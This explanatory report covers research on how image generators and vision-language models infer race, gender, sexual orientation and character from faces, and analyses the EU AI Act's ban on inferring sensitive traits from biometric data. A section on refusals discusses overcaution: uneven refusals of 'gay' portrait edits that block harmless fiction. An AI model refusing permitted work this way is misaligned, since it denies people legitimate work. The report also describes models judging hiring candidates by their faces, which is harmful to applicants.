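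The researchers also asked for pictures of people with and without a criminal record. With their first prompt, GPT refused 79% of the requests for a Black person with a record and 17% of those for a Black person without one. The pictures it produced often had mugshot backgrounds and police placards. Once the prompt excluded these, both models carried out more than 97% of the requests. Networks then distinguished the "criminal" pictures from the "innocent" ones 77% of the time for Gemini and 86% for GPT. The police imagery may have triggered the earlier refusals more than the idea that a criminal record shows in a face.

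The main tests ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Informal reruns as late as 31 August 2026 gave consistent results, but products built on the same model families can behave differently. In March 2026 the web version of Gemini still made such edits, while the web version of GPT refused.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's newer image models would pass the same test. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts designed to break its rules. Of the 3,112 pictures the model produced, 685 broke the rules, and the filters caught all but 27 of those. OpenAI does not break these figures down by type of violation, so readers can't tell from them what happens to a request to make someone look gay. For the later GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, OpenAI added a check that considers the input picture and the prompt together. That could help, since an ordinary portrait and the word "gay" are both harmless on their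 own.

### Measuring faces that belong to nobody

When a real person's label is in doubt, the best remedy is often to ask them. A synthetic face has no gender identity, ancestry or official ethnicity to ask about, so the only race or gender it can have is the one viewers see in it. Viewers' judgements are therefore the proper ground truth for synthetic faces.

Instead of asking for one-word labels, researchers can ask people how similar a picture looks to faces of one group or another, and average the answers. A face that viewers find about equally similar to two groups then gets a score in between, whereas FairFace's voting rule would usually force it into one category. The score still depends on who the viewers are, so a panel in Lagos and a panel in Oslo might score the same picture differently. *Physiognomy Revisited* deliberately avoided human judges, because asking people to guess sexual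 orientation from faces could encourage the habit the paper criticises. It therefore can't show whether anyone else would think the "gay" edits look gay.

Psychologists have long used graded scales of this kind to study first impressions of character. For example, they ask people to rate the trustworthiness of many faces, then use statistics to find which features of shape and texture go with high ratings. They can then alter a synthetic face step by step to make it look more or less trustworthy to most people.

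*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, PNAS Nexus, August 2026) used such faces to test four chatbots. In most of the 13 experiments, a model was given two versions of a synthetic face and had to choose, for example, which person was more competent, or which one to hire as a university president, fund as a start-up founder or trust with a retirement portfolio. The table shows how often each model chose the face that people would usually rate as more competent. The "similar faces" columns cover only the pairs with the smallest difference.

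| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, similar faces | Hiring and money, all pairs | Hiring and money, similar faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

A model with no preference would score 50%. All three newer models relied on looks more than GPT-4o did when recommending whom to hire or fund, although they are better at reasoning. The tests do not include later models, such as the one described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

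GPT-4o also chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time when asked who was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster. In 66% of trials with macaques, it chose those that people had rated as nice over those rated as mean. It is unlikely to have seen character ratings of macaques in training, so it probably learned something general about which features people trust.

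These percentages measure agreement with human first impressions, not accuracy. The faces are not of real people, and earlier research has found that such impressions of real people have little or no basis. The set-up also encouraged the models to answer, since the prompts told them to go with their instincts when unsure, and Lehr and colleagues had dropped questions about crime that GPT-4o would not answer in a pilot. The study therefore shows which answers the models favour when they choose, but much less about how often they would make such judgements unprompted.

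Lehr and colleagues suggest that the models may exaggerate human bias. They estimate that a person would choose the more competent-looking face 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. But a model trained on the writing of millions of people may behave more like a crowd than like one person. If 21 people each independently chose the more competent-looking face 63% of the time, their majority would choose it about 88% of the time. The gap could therefore reflect greater consistency rather than stronger prejudice. Job applicants would have reason to worry either way, since a hundred employers using the same model would all prefer the same faces.

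Faces that people see as competent tend to look more masculine. A model that shows no open preference for men could still favour them by favouring competent-looking faces, although the study did not test this.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, develop software for robots that infers "apparent personality" from faces. They distinguish this first impression from a person's actual personality. Such software can validly measure what strangers would think of someone, but a robot that treated a customer as dishonest because of that measure would be making the same mistake as the strangers.

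### Filling in a missing gender or race

Models sometimes assign a gender to a figure even when the picture contains no information about it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues generated 60 pictures of faceless or hidden figures for each of 15 occupations, and a human reviewer removed any that revealed the figure's gender. They showed the remaining pictures to four models with downloadable weights. When the researchers asked what the person in the picture was doing, three of the models almost always gave gender-neutral answers. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes added a gender, usually male.

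The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" All four models called every firefighter male. They also called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Make-up artists were the only group that all four models consistently called female, and three of the four also consistently called nurses female.

These are poor guesses even by the standards of stereotyping. A model that relied only on the occupation would call every hairdresser female and be right about 92% of real American hairdressers. One of the Qwen models answered "male" for 88% of the pictures. If its answers were unrelated to the person's actual gender, it would be right about only

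0.88 × 0.08 + 0.12 × 0.92 = 0.18

or 18% of them. For one florist, the model's written reasoning noted that flower shops are associated with women, and then gave the answer "male".

The researchers measured whether the models' internal numbers for each patch of a picture were closer to words like "man" or "woman". For some occupations, such as babysitter, the numbers were closer to the female words even though the model's answer was male. This female signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the output. The paper's title calls this suppressing "female representations", but the signal reflected the scene, since no gender was visible. Changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink also made the numbers lean less toward the male words.

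A chatbot can avoid the problem by writing "person", but an image generator that draws a doctor's face has to give it some skin colour. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces bias in such images to the reward model, a program that scores how good a picture is or how well it fits the prompt. A generator starts from random noise, and developers can improve the result by repeatedly adjusting that noise to raise the score. The researchers did this with prompts that did not mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital".

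With two popular reward models, more than 80% of the pictures that originally showed Black people were later classified as showing White people. With one of the models, more than 39% of the pictures that originally showed women were later classified as showing men. The developers had meant to improve the quality of the pictures, and nobody had asked for a change of race.

An image generator's racial bias shows up only across many pictures, because a single picture of a white doctor is not a mistake. Someone also has to decide what the racial mix should be. A generator could match the share of Black doctors in one country or in the world, or show every group equally often, and these choices give very different results.

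Models can fill in an occupation from a face in the same way. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, showed five small models 420 cropped FairFace photographs and made them choose from 32 labels, including "criminal". One model chose "criminal" for a man in a turban and gave the turban as its reason. Such answers were rare. The models chose "criminal" eight times in about 2,100 answers when they gave no reasons, and five times when they did. The stated reasons are not very informative. One model cited a smile as its reason for calling a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker.

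### When a refusal is worth its cost

Users lose very little when a chatbot refuses to guess someone's sexual orientation from a photograph. Sighted people can't see it there either, so the refusal doesn't put blind people who rely on the chatbot's descriptions at a disadvantage.

Perceived gender is different, because most sighted people see it at a glance. A blind user who hears that a wedding photograph shows "a person beside a person" learns much less than a sighted viewer would. For this reason, Microsoft kept its gender labels for Seeing AI when it retired them for most customers. A model can also describe how someone looks without stating their gender identity, for example "a bearded person in a dark suit" or "someone who looks like a woman in her sixties", though the description may still upset the person in the picture. If a caption gives the person's pronouns, the model can use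 those instead.

Leaving out race can make a description useless. A photograph of a 1960s sit-in at a segregated lunch counter makes little sense to someone who doesn't know which people look Black and which look white. Auditors checking whether an image generator draws only white doctors also need to classify faces by perceived race, perhaps thousands of them, but the faces are synthetic, so no real person's privacy is at stake. A rule against ever mentioning race would block these uses along with the harmful ones.

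Uneven refusals also have a drawback. Because GPT refused "gay" edits more often than "straight" ones, a novelist would have had more trouble getting a portrait of a gay character than one of a straight character, even though refusing protects nobody when the character is fictional.

Refusals are least useful when a model makes decisions about people, because a face can affect the decision even if the model never describes it. An employer could test for this by submitting the same application with different photographs and comparing the recommendations. Lehr and colleagues suggest the simpler safeguard of keeping photographs of faces out of high-stakes decisions. An employer loses little useful information by doing so, since a face is poor evidence of how well someone will do a job.

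## The European Union's ban on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

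The most detailed official account of the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the ban covers

According to the guidelines, a system is illegal only if it meets five conditions. Someone must sell it, put it into service or use it. It must be a biometric categorisation system, it must categorise people individually, and it must do so from their biometric data. Its purpose must be to infer one of the listed traits.

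The ban applies to developers and to the organisations that use their software. It does not apply to someone who asks a chatbot about a stranger out of curiosity, because the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a "deployer", the legal term for a user.

Biometric categorisation means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. The definition excludes a feature that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a filter that lets online shoppers see how glasses would look on them. A social media platform that infers users' politics from their photographs to send them political messages cannot rely on this exclusion because the inference, though it may be ancillary to the advertising, is not technically necessary.

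The ban does not cover a system that categorises a whole group without looking at individuals. But the guidelines count "attribute estimation" software, which produces totals by age, gender or ethnicity, as individual categorisation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists this software as an example of what falls outside the ban, but this seems to be a misreading. Software that reports 40 white and 12 Black customers has normally labelled each of the 52 faces first.

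The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Facial images, voices, gaits and typing rhythms all count. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, such data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition omits that requirement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat the omission as deliberate, so the Act also applies to a camera that sorts strangers without identifying them. However, one of the Act's recitals (the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law) links the term "biometric data" to the GDPR's narrower definition.

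Clothes and accessories are not biometric data, so the ban applies to a camera system that infers religion from a face but not to one that infers it from a headscarf or a cross.

This distinction is hard to apply to software that infers sexual orientation. Critics of Wang and Kosinski argued that their software detected glasses, make-up and lighting, and Dawei Wang found a signal even in the borders of the pictures. Software that analysed only the borders would hardly be using biometric data. But a company whose software processes whole faces would struggle to use this as a defence, because the Act names facial images as biometric data, whichever part of the image the software relies on.

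### Gender, age and ethnic origin

Gender and age are not on the list of banned inferences. The Act's recitals mention sex and age as possible categories for biometric categorisation, and the 2025 guidelines give the example of an advertising display that changes with the viewer's age or gender. Selling a gender classifier like those in *Gender Shades* is therefore not banned.

The position on ethnic origin is less clear. The GDPR protects data on "racial or ethnic origin", whereas the ban mentions only race, which the Act does not define. The 2025 guidelines use ethnicity as an example of individual categorisation, but add that the other conditions must also hold. The 2026 draft treats ethnic origin as outside the ban. Software that infers it is instead "high-risk", which means it is legal but subject to extra rules. The European Commission gives the example of airport cameras that categorise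 travellers by ethnic origin, partly to support "targeted operational measures". Yet *Prohibited practices*, a summary of the bans by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, has "ethnicity" where the Act has "race".

The draft's distinction between race and ethnic origin is hard to apply to the labels that classifiers use. FairFace, for example, counts Latino as a race. A company that sells software for detecting "Middle Eastern" faces might escape the ban by calling the category an ethnic origin, and a company that sells an alarm triggered by Uyghur faces could try the same argument. The Court of Justice could prevent this by interpreting "race" to include ethnic origin.

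### The exception for datasets

The ban exempts the "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", such as collections of photographs. Auditors and developers need this exemption to check whether a dataset represents every group. The guidelines give the example of labelling data so that recruitment software does not disadvantage members of an ethnic group. They also allow police to filter suspected child abuse images by gender, age or scars to help identify victims.

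Read literally, the exception could defeat the ban, because an advertiser with a lawful collection of photographs could say that it was only labelling them by sexual orientation. The guidelines explain the exception mainly by the need for representative data. That suggests a more sensible reading, in which the exception covers labels used to improve a dataset but not labels used to decide how to treat the people in the pictures.

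The exception also mentions "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Commission takes this to cover only the labelling and filtering of datasets by police. On that reading, officers could sort seized images but could not use a street camera to infer the race of everyone who walked past. A police force might read the words more broadly, as permission to infer anyone's race.

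### Applying the rules to examples

The table applies the Act to four examples, and adds the Commission's airport because none of the four is clearly high-risk.

| Use | Banned | High-risk | Duty to inform people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertiser sorts photographs by sexual orientation | Yes | – | – |
| A shop's camera counts men and women | No | No, under the draft | Yes |
| A researcher balances a dataset by skin tone | No | Probably not | Probably not, if solely for research |
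| A lender estimates ethnic origin from surnames | No | Not as biometrics | No |
| An airport sorts travellers by ethnic origin | No, under the draft | Yes | Usually |

The advertiser's case is the easiest because the 2025 guidelines include an almost identical one. It makes no difference whether the advertiser wants to offer gay users a discount or exclude them.

Since 2 August 2026, the shop has had to tell customers that it uses such a system. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the shop does not have to tell them why. A sign at the door might therefore satisfy the law without mentioning gender. *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says people must receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the system, and gives the example of software that groups visitors by age. Fines for breaking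 this rule can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

Whether the shop's software is also high-risk is less certain. The Act applies that label to biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes. Sex is a protected attribute in European discrimination law, but the draft guidelines, relying on another recital, limit the phrase to traits that the GDPR treats as sensitive, which do not include gender. But according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's final guidelines on transparency treat all biometric categorisation systems as high-risk unless the Act bans them. The two documents are hard to reconcile, and the shop would be wise to check the final version of the draft guidelines.

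According to the 2025 guidelines, a researcher who sorts people by skin colour is not inferring their race, and the exception for datasets would apply in any case. The Act also excludes systems built solely for scientific research. A company that did the same work on a commercial product might still have to inform the people in the pictures, because the duty to inform also covers systems that do not analyse people in real time.

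Distinguishing skin colour from race makes sense for a researcher testing cameras, but it is less convincing for a shop that sends guards after customers with dark skin. The shop could avoid the word "race" and still treat people in the way the ban was meant to prevent, although it could be breaking discrimination law. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar concern about systems that avoid openly inferring a sensitive trait but produce much the same results.

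### Surnames and indirect inference

A surname is not a physical or behavioural characteristic, so a method like BISG falls outside both the ban and the rules on biometric categorisation. BISG may not count as AI under the Act, because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and BISG multiplies figures from census tables according to a fixed formula. A language model that guesses ethnicity from a name would be an AI system, but it would not be using biometric data.

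The lender still has to comply with the GDPR, which generally forbids processing data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In August 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, were published online (case C-184/20). Readers could infer a man's sexual orientation from his husband's name. The court held that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait have the same protection as data that state it.

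A surname can reveal ethnic origin in the same indirect way. If the ruling were taken to its limit, every customer list would be sensitive data, since almost any surname gives some indication of ancestry. The ruling applies much more clearly to a lender that calculates and records each customer's probable ethnic origin than to one that only stores names. Using BISG to look for discrimination, as American regulators do, would therefore face a legal obstacle in Europe separate from the AI Act's rules on biometrics.

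### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for biometric categorisation and other stand-alone uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not suspend the ban on inferring sensitive traits, which was already in force.

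The delay matters for validity because developers of high-risk systems will have to document their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, which is close to what Jacobs and Wallach recommend. Under the new dates, the maker of the airport's software does not have to do this until the end of 2027. If it puts the software on the market before then and does not significantly change the design afterwards, it may never have to, unless the software is intended for public authorities, in which case the deadline is 2 August 2030. The maker of a gender classifier would never have to document its assumptions if the Commission keeps gender out of the high-risk category.

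The Omnibus also made it easier to look for bias. Previously, the Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as race, for this purpose. A new Article 4a extends this permission to developers and users of all AI systems and models. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but lawmakers kept the test of "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

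A company that uses Article 4a must first establish that it could not correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

These conditions suit a company testing its own product, but they are a poor fit for a public benchmark, which is useful because many outside researchers can download it and repeat one another's tests. A project like Sony's FHIBE would therefore need a different legal basis, such as the participants' explicit consent. Article 4a also allows most companies to look for bias but doesn't require it. Developers of high-risk systems do have that duty, but the Omnibus postponed it.

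### Harm or invalidity

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission bases the ban on the harm that inferring traits such as sexual orientation could cause, rather than on doubts about whether the software works. Someone could extract sensitive information from a person's biometric data without their knowledge and then, for example, refuse them a service because of their supposed race. The Commission also says that sorting people by race or by sexual or political orientation violates their dignity. The recital on the ban, which DATUREX's *Recital 30* reproduces, does not give a reason for it.

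In the Act's recital on emotion recognition software, which infers feelings from faces or voices, lawmakers expressed "serious concerns" about its scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They listed limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability among its shortcomings. All three objections would also apply to much of the software that infers sexual orientation, but lawmakers did not raise them there, which suggests that the omission was deliberate.

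Despite doubts about the science, the Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, where employers and teachers have power over the people they monitor, and it allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It classifies emotion recognition in other settings as high-risk. The ban on inferring sexual orientation applies in all settings, although it is not based on a finding that such inferences fail.

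Harm is the sturdier basis. A ban that depended on race being undetectable would have been in trouble once Gichoya and colleagues showed that software can detect it in X-rays. Under the Act as written, a developer gains nothing by proving that its classifier is accurate. (Software that looks for pneumonia and happens to encode race is a different matter, because the ban applies only to systems whose aim is to infer a listed trait.)

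But harm does not explain the list of traits very well. The list omits gender, yet a service can also turn people away because of their supposed gender, and a gender classifier can humiliate a transgender customer or put them in danger. Giggle for Girls lost its case in Australia under discrimination law, and a similar app in the EU would also fall under discrimination law rather than this ban. Lawmakers may have thought that gender classifiers have more harmless uses, but so does software that describes other aspects of people's appearance.

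### Whether a wrong guess counts

The ban covers systems that infer people's race or sexual orientation. Because the text says "their" race or sexual orientation, a company might argue that software that labels a straight man gay has not inferred his sexual orientation. Kingsoft, the Chinese cloud company, defended its Uyghur label in a similar way.

The 2025 guidelines largely rule out the argument that a system must infer a trait correctly to fall under the ban. Their examples include software that "claims to be capable" of deducing race from a voice, and advertising based on users' "assumed" sexual orientation. The ban depends on the system's objective, so a developer whose product fails has still broken the law. If accuracy were required, developers could defend themselves by showing that their software doesn't work. Authorities would also have to establish the true sexual orientation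 of people in photographs before they could act, which would mean investigating the information the ban is meant to protect.

The Court of Justice has taken the same approach to the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that in a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, the court treated processing that allows sensitive information to be revealed as processing of sensitive data. The court also held that it does not matter whether the information is correct. If an employer rejects a man because software wrongly labels him gay, he suffers much the same harm as a gay man rejected because of a correct label.

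### Objections and enforcement

Many critics wanted a wider ban. In 2021 the LGBTQ organisation All Out, with support from the digital rights group Access Now, campaigned for the EU to outlaw software that predicts gender or sexual orientation, but lawmakers banned only the prediction of sexual orientation. In a joint opinion on the draft Act that year, the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on using biometric data to categorise people by ethnicity or gender, and on AI systems whose scientific validity is unproven. They also wanted to ban all automated recognition of faces, voices and other human features in public places, which would have ruled out the shop's camera.

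A ban on all gender classification would have protected transgender and non-binary people better, but it would have needed a careful exception for audits and for software that describes photographs to blind users. Regulators applying the ban on unproven systems to a gender classifier would have had to decide whether its developer claimed to measure perceived gender or gender identity.

Companies have complained more about cost and uncertainty. According to the Omnibus's recitals, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. This is a reasonable argument for postponing detailed technical duties, but a weaker one for leaving the boundary between race and ethnic origin unclear, since a company that misjudges it risks the Act's highest fines.

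How the ban fits with the GDPR is also disputed, since the GDPR sometimes allows companies to process sensitive data if people consent. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the AI Act is not supposed to affect the GDPR, and asks for guidance on inferences that the GDPR would allow and the Act forbids. The Commission answers that the ban further restricts what is lawful. That seems workable, because the GDPR permits such processing but does not require it, so a company can obey both laws by not making the inference. Under the Commission's reading, a dating site could not offer to guess its users' sexual orientation from their faces, even if every user agreed.

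National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It is unclear how often these bodies had used their powers against biometric categorisation by late 2026.
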